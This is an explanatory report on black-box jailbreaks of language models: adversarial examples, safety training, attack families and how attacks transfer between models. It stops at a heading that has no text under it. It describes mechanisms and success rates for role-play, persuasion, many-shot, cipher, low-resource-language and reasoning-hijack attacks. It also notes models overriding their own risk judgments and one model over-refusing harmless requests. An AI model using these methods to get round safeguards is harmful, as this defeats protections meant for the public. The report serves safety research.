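# Black-box adversarial attacks on frontier language models and the limits of safety training

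## What is an adversarial example, and what does a black-box attacker see?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and often add further checks around the model. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to answer a request that the training or the checks were meant to block. Most people who write jailbreaks cannot inspect the model they are attacking. They send it text and read what comes back, which is called a *black-box attack*. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, describes even safety-trained models as vulnerable. It adds that the attacks use the ordinary natural-language interface and need no conventional software flaw, so they apply to a broad range of deployed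 systems.

An *adversarial example* is an input crafted to make a trained model behave in a way its developer did not intend. Jailbreaks are one type, and researchers were studying others long before chatbots existed.

### Small changes to images

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to make adversarial examples. Both used the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes. An attacker who has the gradient can change every input number slightly in the direction that does the most damage.

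The usual definition comes from image classifiers. Let *f* be a classifier that maps an image *x*, a long list of pixel values, to a label. An adversarial example is *x* + *d*, where *d* is a change such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for some measure of size, and ε is a limit small enough that a person sees the same picture. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for these inputs. The researchers looked for the smallest *d* that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range, rather than fixing ε in advance. For a neural network, the exact *d* is too hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They found a change that was hard to see and produced a wrong label for every network and every image they tried.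 In one set of pictures, the network labelled every image correctly before the change and as "ostrich" after it. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

Random noise does far less damage than crafted changes. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the result, and the network still got about half of the digits right. Crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. They pictured adversarial examples as low-probability pockets in the space of inputs, which optimisation finds easily but random sampling around an image rarely hits. A developer who tests a model only on ordinary or noisy inputs can therefore miss the failure.

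The other group came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files and described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker starts with a malicious file and looks for the version that the detector scores as most innocent, within a maximum distance from the original. The attack seeks the lowest score because a defender could catch a file just under the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. The distance limit represents cost or effort, and its form depends on the task. A spammer can change only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement, and an attacker can add content to a PDF file but cannot feasibly remove it.

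There are several proposed explanations for why such tiny changes work. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which defined the inputs by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", attributed their effect to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each shift is invisible, but an image has many thousands of pixels, so the total change in the score can be large.

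More than a decade of work has not produced a general fix. In *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to bounded image changes a "toy" problem and consider it largely unsolved. In a common version of the problem, the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Theorists are also still studying it, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

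### What changes when the input is text

The size limit on *d* keeps the right answer fixed. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the classifier's output, but this isn't an attack because the right answer has changed too. Rando and colleagues point out that the property under attack in a chat model doesn't depend on the input in this way, since the model should never produce harmful instructions, whatever the prompt. An attacker can therefore write a prompt of any length and style, even if it looks nothing like the original request or looks suspicious to a human reader.

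What has to survive is the request itself. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) states the goal as turning a malicious input that the model should reject into another with the same intent that the model answers. In a slightly simplified notation, let *M* be the model, *x* a harmful request, and *F*(*x*) the forbidden set, meaning all answers that would really supply what *x* asks for. The attacker looks for a prompt *x*′ such that

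*x*′ carries the same request as *x*, and *M*(*x*′) ∈ *F*(*x*).

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and an answer the next time. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, therefore require only that the probability of a harmful output exceed a threshold *p*. In the notation above, the second condition becomes Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *F*(*x*)] > *p*. The value of *p* that should worry a developer depends on how many tries an attacker gets.

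This goal doesn't include a distance between *x* and *x*′, which makes theoretical results harder to prove. *Mission Impossible* (2024) defines a jailbreak in much the same way, as a prompt that keeps a harmful concept and moves the model's output into a harmful set, and proves that jailbreaks are unavoidable under its assumptions. The proof requires a limit on how far the attacker can shift the model's distribution over outputs, an idea borrowed from the image literature. The theorem is informative about models that fit this assumption, and whether a deployed chat model does is an empirical question.

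The forbidden set is hard to define. A program can check whether a label is wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so in practice researchers leave the decision to a *judge*, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The choice of judge affects every success rate in the literature. Trivial solutions also count as successes unless the definition excludes them. In an example from Rando and colleagues, a user asks a model to repeat a harmful text that the user has provided. The output is harmful, but the attacker has learned nothing. The requirement that an answer *supply* what the request asks for is meant to exclude such cases.

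A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Formally, it is a single procedure *T*, fixed in advance, such that *M*(*T*(*x*)) is in *F*(*x*) for most requests *x* in the domain. It is more serious than a jailbreak that works for only one request, because an attacker who has found *T* can apply it to new requests with almost no extra effort. The counterpart in the image literature is a single small pattern that causes errors on most pictures.

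Text also makes the search harder. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but there is no token one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the gradient gives only rough guidance. Trying every string is impossible too, because a list of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ different strings of 30 tokens.

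Carlini and colleagues measured how this affected the automated attacks of 2023. They let two published methods, both with full access to the model, change up to 30 tokens of a conversation to make the model produce a chosen toxic word or phrase. In the easier of two placements, the better method succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an early model without any safety training, and 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training. The 8% reflects the weakness of the search at least as much as the strength of the model, because the published methods also failed on test cases where the researchers had guaranteed, by brute force, that a working input existed. Attacks on models that also accept pictures worked easily when the researchers altered the picture instead of the text.

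Simple algorithms beat any human attacker against image classifiers, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts working by trial and error routinely outdo automated methods against language models. This matters for the black-box setting in particular because a person who writes in plain language doesn't need gradients.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

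Developers train a chat model in stages and teach it to refuse requests late in the process. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting base model has picked up a lot of knowledge, some of it dangerous, along with the biases and abuse in its sources. It is a poor assistant and may follow a question with more questions, because web pages contain few neat pairs of instruction and answer.

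*Instruction tuning* deals with that. The developer continues training on a much smaller and cleaner collection of instructions with good responses, and the model learns to respond to a request instead of extending it. It also learns the chat format, in which the application inserts special markers between the user's turns and the model's. A user of an ordinary chat product controls only the text of their own messages. Carlini and colleagues stress that the attacker cannot rewrite the markers or what comes right before the model's reply.

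*Safety fine-tuning* is the training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, using the same methods as the rest of the process. Developers can train the model directly on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. They can also use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, the chat model becomes more likely to refuse. Real pipelines mix and repeat these steps, so instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning are less distinct in practice than in theory.

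The model acquires its capabilities before it learns to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers as trying to recover capabilities that the later training was supposed to curb.

Providers seldom rely on this training alone. A *safeguard* is any measure that blocks misuse, whether trained into the model or placed around it. Vassilev and colleagues list many of the second kind. The provider can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. It can run a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. It can reword a user's message before the main model receives it, or run several altered copies of the message and combine the results. Outside the conversation, it can keep logs, cap usage, check identities and ban users. Someone who attacks a commercial product faces all of these safeguards at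 once.

### Levels of access

An attacker's options depend on what the target returns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A fourth belongs below them, in which the attacker gets nothing from the target until the attack is under way.

| Access | What the attacker gets from the target | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal states and gradients | A model whose developer has published the weights |
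| Black-box with scores | Text, plus the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens | Some interfaces for software developers |
| Black-box, text only | The generated text, a refusal or a block | A public chat product |
| No queries before the attack | Nothing | An attack prepared entirely on another model |

Seeing only text instead of scores hinders an attacker more than it may seem. When an attempt fails, an attacker with scores can still tell whether the refusal became a little less likely, and keep the change if it did, whereas two failed attempts may look identical in text alone. Research on image classifiers shows that losing the scores slows attackers down but does not stop them. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that estimate the gradient from scores and others that need only the final label, and report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Those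 figures concern classifiers with continuous inputs and do not carry over to chat models, but they still give providers a reason to withhold scores, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the possible defences.

An attacker who cannot query the target has to develop the attack on a *surrogate model*, an accessible stand-in, and hope that it also works on the target. This is called a *transfer attack*. Biggio and colleagues described an early version in 2013, in which the less informed attacker trained a substitute detector on similar data and attacked that.

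"Black-box" has two meanings in this literature. Vassilev and colleagues define it by knowledge, as an attacker who knows little or nothing about how the system works. Nasr and colleagues define it by access, and assume that the attacker may understand the design of the defence and have plenty of computing power. The second meaning fits frontier models better, because developers publish long accounts of how they train and protect these models, which anyone can read without access to the weights. Customers allowed to fine-tune a model fall outside the black-box setting under either definition, because they change the model itself.

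Even the text a commercial product returns is hard to interpret. A refusal may come from the model or from a classifier in front of it, and the attacker often cannot tell which. The provider may also change the system without announcing it. Outside researchers have the same problems, and Rando and colleagues count unannounced updates among the main reasons why published results on closed models are hard to reproduce.

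### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with *prompt injection*. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped popularise the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wrote a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" because he kept seeing one term used for the other (Willison, 2024). In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and works against the developer's intentions. In the kind of prompt injection that worries security staff most, the user is honest, and a third party plants text in something the model will read for the user, such as a web page or an email.

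In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow it. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by strictly separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation. It takes in one stream of tokens and predicts the next token, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

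Jailbreaks and prompt injection also differ in the harm they do. Nasr and colleagues associate jailbreaks with content that is dangerous to the public, and prompt injection with damage to a particular user, such as stolen data or emails sent in that user's name. The attacker's constraints differ too. Someone who plants text in another person's documents may have to hide it, whereas Carlini and colleagues observe that a user who attacks a model from their own account has no need for stealth. The two problems share some techniques and defences, but the subject from here on is jailbreaks.

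## What kinds of input get past safety training, and why?

Most explanations of why jailbreaks work start from two causes proposed in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to continue text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the rest of that training. The other is *mismatched generalisation*, in which the model understands a kind of input that its safety training never covered and answers it like any other request.

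### How the two causes work

The conflict between objectives is visible in the formula that developers optimise. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, OpenAI used a form of RLHF that adjusts the model π to maximise, in simplified notation,

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ E[log π(*z*)].

Here *r* is the preference model's score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The KL term, weighted by β, measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of π₀, the model before this stage. The last term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text *z*. Only *r* can favour a refusal, but it also rewards helpful answers, and the other two terms keep the model close to how it wrote before. Wei and colleagues argue that the trade-off therefore lies in the objective itself, and that more data or a larger model won't remove it.

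The researchers tested this theory by changing one element of an attack at a time. One attack made GPT-4 begin its reply with words that a refusal was unlikely to follow. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests under this attack, and to 6% when the opening was neutral. Another attack discouraged the phrasing that refusals normally use. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its instructions. With 32 requests, these differences are five and eight answers, but both are in the direction the theory predicts.

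Attackers can exploit mismatched generalisation by finding inputs that a model understands well enough to answer but on which its safety training doesn't work reliably. Many such inputs exist because safety training uses far less data than pretraining, and less varied data. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. Both models had probably learned the encoding from the internet without ever seeing a refusal written in it. The researchers had no access to the training data, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

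### Attacks that set objectives against each other

*Role and fiction framing* asks the model to speak as a character or write a story, so refusing means breaking character and ignoring an instruction. In 2023 a popular role-play template worked on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. That training was too broad, because Claude refused even a harmless request in the same template, and also too narrow, because other attacks still worked.

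Those figures are out of date. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed ways of disguising a request, including role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of almost 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. These results are weak evidence about stories written for a single request, which have no fixed wording for a model to recognise.

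*Persuasion* gives the model a reason to help, often a plausible professional one. It appeals to the helpfulness that developers want, and honest users give the same reasons. In Franco's tests, an attacker model rewrote each request persuasively, once, without seeing any reply from the target. This worked in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the newest model was clearly not the most resistant. He describes the remaining weakness as "contextual, not lexical", because the successful prompts changed the apparent purpose of a request and did not hide its words.

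Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Language models pick up patterns from their input, so they tend to continue this one by complying again. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured success rates between 12.5% and 50% on four models, three of them small and open and none of them current. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses the same mechanism as a defense by appending an example of a refusal to the prompt.

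Long prompts can get past safety training even when the added text is harmless. Shah and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with long, innocent text, and the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.7% to 58.8%. The model can't have been copying a pattern of compliance with harmful requests, because the added text contained none. They suspect that the safety data mostly pair a request with an immediate refusal. If so, this would be a case of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't extend to all the inputs the model can handle.

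*Machine-found strings* come from a program that searches for text to add to a request, usually text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A model that has begun this way tends to continue, and the strings are often unlike anything in the safety data, so both causes seem to be at work. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 44% to 87% on five open models from 2023 and 2024 for a well-known method that needs the target's gradients. A black-box attacker can use this method only for transfer attacks.

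### Attacks that use inputs outside the safety data

*Disguised or encoded text* hides the request from anything that relies on familiar wording, but the model can still read it. The rates of 34% and 38% from 2023 no longer hold for well-known disguises. Franco's six fixed disguises, which included encodings and ciphers, almost never worked. Wei and colleagues had already tested versions of most of them, and developers have had years to train against them.

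*Less-used languages* work on the same principle, since a model can learn a language in pretraining even though nearly all its safety examples are in English. In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests in Kiswahili. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) repeated the test in four African languages on commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Translation alone now mostly failed, and only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The study used only 47 requests, and none of these models is recent.

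The gap remains wide in small open models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three of them in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages and 43.9% in the least-used ones. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also found a gap in GPT-4o Mini, where attacks succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. But a low rate of harmful answers can be misleading, because the model may not have understood the requests. In the same paper, Aya 101 looked 35 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English only because it understood so little Yoruba.

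Attackers can use images and audio, which safety training may cover less well. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety training as commonly strongest for text. In tests on seven models reported in *Beyond Text* (2025), attacks that made simple changes to images and audio succeeded more than 75% of the time in some subject areas.

Adding an image doesn't always make an attack more effective, though. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) gave 363 scenarios to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, each once as text and once with an image. Human raters found some harm in 26.0% of responses to the text versions and 24.4% of responses to the image versions. For speech, *The Alignment Curse* (2026) reports that attacks written as text and then spoken did as well as attacks designed for audio,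 and often better. Some weaknesses in newer input types may therefore carry over from text.

Ford and colleagues also ran every scenario in Mexican Spanish, where role-play was less effective than in English and openly harmful images were more effective. Overall success fell from 27.8% in English to 22.6% in Spanish. Under a simple version of mismatched generalisation, safety weakens with distance from English, so success should have risen. Different people rated the results in each language, which could explain some of the overall drop but not why the two kinds of attack moved in opposite directions.

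### Which layers fail: the four-checkpoint study

Success rates by family don't show which defence an attack got past. To investigate this, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (February 2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, modelled a chat system as a sequence of four checks. Before the model answers, one check examines the request's wording and another its purpose. The other two do the same for the answer. The researchers rewrote 81 harmful requests with 13 techniques, each aimed at one check. Including the plain requests, they ran 3,312 single-turn tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

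A judge model graded every response on a four-step scale from full refusal to full compliance. The attacks achieved full compliance in 22.6% of tests. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also calculated a weighted score, which gives one third of a point to responses that supply part of the content and two thirds to those that supply most of it. That score was 52.7%. The table shows the rate of full compliance, with the weighted score in brackets.

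| Check that the rewriting targets | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 2% (7%) | 2% (7%) | 11% (21%) |
| Wording of the request | 3% (10%) | 3% (8%) | 12% (22%) |
| Purpose of the request | 7% (62%) | 3% (45%) | 33% (72%) |
| Wording of the answer | 61% (87%) | 24% (51%) | 34% (78%) |
| Purpose of the answer | 47% (82%) | 39% (80%) | 33% (78%) |

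Disguising the wording of a request did little to get past safety training. Altering letters or word fragments was even slightly less effective than asking plainly, and in some replies the model pointed out the trick before refusing. Giving the request a respectable purpose had a much larger effect, but mainly on partial answers. GPT-5 and Claude seldom complied in full, but they often gave much of the content. Techniques aimed at the answer were the most effective. GPT-5 was most vulnerable to those that targeted the answer's wording, and Claude to those that targeted the answer's purpose.

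The prompts aimed at the answer checks also gave the request a legitimate purpose, so their scores reflect both tactics and don't establish that the answer checks are weaker than the check on the request's purpose. The researchers also couldn't see whether any of these systems had four separate checks. They inferred which layer failed from the type of prompt that worked, and they call the four-part model an abstraction.

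The grading also has limits. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was one of the models under test, although it matched human grading on 91 of 100 responses. The weighted score also depends on what the judge counts as a leak in dual-use subjects. For example, an explanation of how investigators recognise a fraud contains some information about committing one, so a partial-leak grade may sometimes penalise a reasonable answer.

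### Do two causes cover everything?

Researchers don't always agree on which of the two causes applies. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists research and educational framing under competing objectives, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for educational framing. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju attribute the success of legitimate framing to mismatched generalisation, because the models had learned to refuse openly harmful requests but not the same requests in another setting. Both readings are plausible, since the framing appeals to the model's helpfulness and works only where safety training hasn't taught the model to refuse anyway.

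The causes can also act together. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies unfinished text, where objectives conflict because an abrupt refusal goes against the model's learned tendency to keep a passage coherent. Safety training also failed to generalise. When the researchers trained a model to refuse some types of unfinished text, the protection did not extend to the other types, and the model became more vulnerable to most of them.

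Mismatched generalisation also leaves open what fails to generalise. A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may still recognise the harm. Aziz and colleagues found that the internal states of their three models still separated harmful from harmless requests in less-used languages, usually well, even where the models failed to refuse. The signal was often too weak to trigger a refusal. At least in these small models, recognition of harm had carried over to the new languages better than refusal had.

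Reasoning at length before answering can also lead models to comply with harmful requests. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes models that notice a risk in their reasoning and later override their own assessment, which looks like competing objectives played out over several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that made four commercial models reason at length about something harmless before they reached the harmful request. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In open models, the researchers found that the internal signal for refusal weakened as the reasoning grew longer. This is a more specific explanation than saying that safety training didn't cover long reasoning, and it suggests a different fix.

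Neither cause covers requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking. A security tester and a criminal can send the same words and give the same reason. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju attribute the high weighted scores on hacking requests (54% to 67%) to this overlap. A model that helps the criminal may be responding as its developer intended it to respond to the tester, and more training can't teach it to tell the two apart from the text alone.

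### Does greater capability open new kinds of input?

Wei and colleagues predicted that mismatched generalisation would get worse as models improved. In the notation above, *C* grows with capability, and the gap grows too unless *S* grows as fast. Their example was the encoding that GPT-4 could read. When they tried it on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read the request, 91% of the replies were confused or off topic and only 3% were harmful.

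There is good evidence that *C* keeps growing. According to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), models such as Gemini 3 can follow an unfamiliar cipher from instructions in the prompt alone, while the previous generation produced gibberish. In a small test with 50 harmful prompts, *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) found that safety against encoded requests fell with model size across three versions of Llama 3.1.

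Whether *S* keeps up depends on how long developers have known about an input. Franco's near-zero rates for fixed disguises show that developers can close a gap they know about, but he tested old disguises, so his result isn't evidence about ciphers that models have only just become able to read. Capability can also help the defence, since a model that can decode a disguise can recognise it as a disguise. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that success depends mainly on the gap in capability between attacker and target, and forecast that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve. The 2023 prediction therefore holds in a narrow form. More capable models accept more kinds of input, and each new kind is a risk until safety training covers it, but these models aren't necessarily easier to jailbreak overall.

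A model's capability also affects how good its answers are after a successful attack. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) noted that many attacks using ciphers and less-used languages got past refusal but produced poor answers, and warned that stronger models might lose this protection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic later measured the effect in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to science questions and compared the scores with those on the plain questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Transcripts suggested that much of the difference came from decoding ability, since Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

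## Why does an attack made for one model work on another?

A transfer attack, developed on an accessible surrogate model, sometimes works even when the target has a different design and comes from a different company. Researchers first saw this between image classifiers. They can now partly explain why it happens with language models, but in several large experiments attacks failed to transfer.

### From image classifiers to chat models

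Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that an adversarial change computed for one network often fooled others too. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that a single pattern that causes errors on most pictures also works well on other networks.

Researchers don't agree on why attacks transfer between models, even for images. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations from earlier work. Some researchers argue that different networks learn the same fragile features, which are patterns that help predict the label in ordinary data but that a small change can reverse. Others found that transfer depends on how complex the models are and how similar their gradients are. Still others worked out conditions on the data under which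 attacks on simple models transfer.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) extended transfer attacks to chat models. They used a gradient-based search called GCG to find *suffixes*, strings of text added to the end of a request. They ran the search only on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, and then tested the suffixes with 388 harmful requests on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

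| Target | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several tries per request. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Elsewhere, the paper reports somewhat higher figures for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%).

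The suffixes worked even on models that divide text into tokens differently from Vicuna, so the attack's success depended on the text itself rather than a particular sequence of token numbers. Some suffixes contained readable fragments related to the attack's aim, unlike typical adversarial noise in images. But the search also fitted the suffixes to quirks of the open models. As the search continued, the suffixes became more effective against Vicuna and Guanaco, while their success against the commercial models rose at first and then fell.

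GPT-3.5 may have been the most vulnerable target because Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues point out that image attacks transfer unusually well between a model and another model trained to imitate it. If that explains the result, the low success rate against Claude 2 may be due to its differences from Vicuna as well as its safety training. A content filter may also have blocked some attempts before they reached Claude.

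Later models resist this attack much better. *TAO-Attack* (2026) repeated the 2023 set-up with an improved search on Vicuna. The new suffix succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash. All four targets are now old, so the attack was already failing on the generation after the models it first worked on.

Attacks in ordinary language have stayed effective longer. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of published jailbreaks, measured how often attacks made for one model worked on others. The best attack averaged about 43%. It exploited models' tendency to continue from an opening that agrees to the request. Two methods that rewrite the request in natural language also transferred well, which suggests they rely on tendencies common to many models.

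### Why changes to the input can carry over

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its *representation*, the list of numbers a network computes from the input before it produces an answer. They start with a case simple enough to solve exactly.

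Let the first network compute

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*),

where φ(*x*) is the representation, a list of *H* numbers, and *w* is a list of *H* weights. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A second network has a different representation and different weights:

φ̃(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and *w̃* = *Q*ᵀ*w*,

where *Q* is any invertible matrix. The two differences cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input:

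*f̃*(*x*) = (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · (*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

Suppose an attacker finds a change *d* to the input *x* that makes the first network fail. Because the two functions agree on every input, *f̃*(*x* + *d*) = *f*(*x* + *d*), so the second network fails in exactly the same way.

Now suppose that the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a list of numbers *r* to the representation. The first network's output changes by *w* · *r*. The second network's output changes by

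(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · *r* = *w* · (*Qr*).

These are equal for every *r* only if *Q*ᵀ*w* = *w*, which most matrices don't satisfy. Suppose the representation has two numbers, *w* = (1, 0), and *Q* is a quarter turn. Adding *r* = (ε, 0) raises the first network's output by ε. But *Qr* is (0, ε), so the second network's output doesn't change, even though the two networks behave identically on every normal input.

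To estimate how much of the attack survives in general, Gupta and colleagues let *Q* be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. The attacker uses the most damaging *r* of length ε, which points in the same direction as *w*. The ratio of the damage done to the second network to the damage done to the first is then

*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy. On average *R* is zero, because half of all rotations make the attack push the second network in the wrong direction. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is

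E|*R*| ≈ √(2/(π*H*)).

For *H* = 4,096, a common size in open language models, this is about 0.012, so the attack does about 1.2% as much damage to the second network. Much larger values are very unlikely, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The chance that |*R*| reaches *t* is at most 2exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2), so at this size the chance that the attack keeps even a tenth of its effect is below three in a billion.

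The calculation proves that two models can behave identically without sharing a weakness to attacks on their representations. It is less informative about attacks on the input, because it assumes that both networks compute the same function, and perfect transfer follows directly from that assumption. Real models compute only similar functions, and the calculation can't show how similar they must be for an attack to transfer. Gupta and colleagues also concede that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

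### Tests on real networks

The same researchers then tested the distinction on real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and looked for patterns that would make the classifiers mistake one type of object for another. Patterns added to the pixels worked as well, or almost as well, on other classifiers as on those used to compute them. Patterns added to the representations inside the network worked much worse on other classifiers. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

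For language models, they used *soft prompts*, lists of numbers fed directly into the network in place of the numbers that represent tokens. This tested the theory but was not a realistic attack, because nobody can type a soft prompt into a chat product. Soft prompts computed on one of eight models almost never made the others more harmful. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because repeated runs on the same model produced soft prompts that varied widely in strength.

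Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Many soft prompts worked as well on the related models as on the model attacked. The researchers compared the directions of the models' representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for independently developed models. This agrees with the algebra, because *w* · (*Qr*) is almost equal to *w* · *r* when *Q* barely changes anything.

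They also attacked 16 models that accept both text and images, using only text suffixes. They computed each suffix on two of the models and tried it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix. Success seemed higher when the target was built on the same language model as the two used to compute the suffix, while the image component made little difference.

### Which attacks transfer, and between which models

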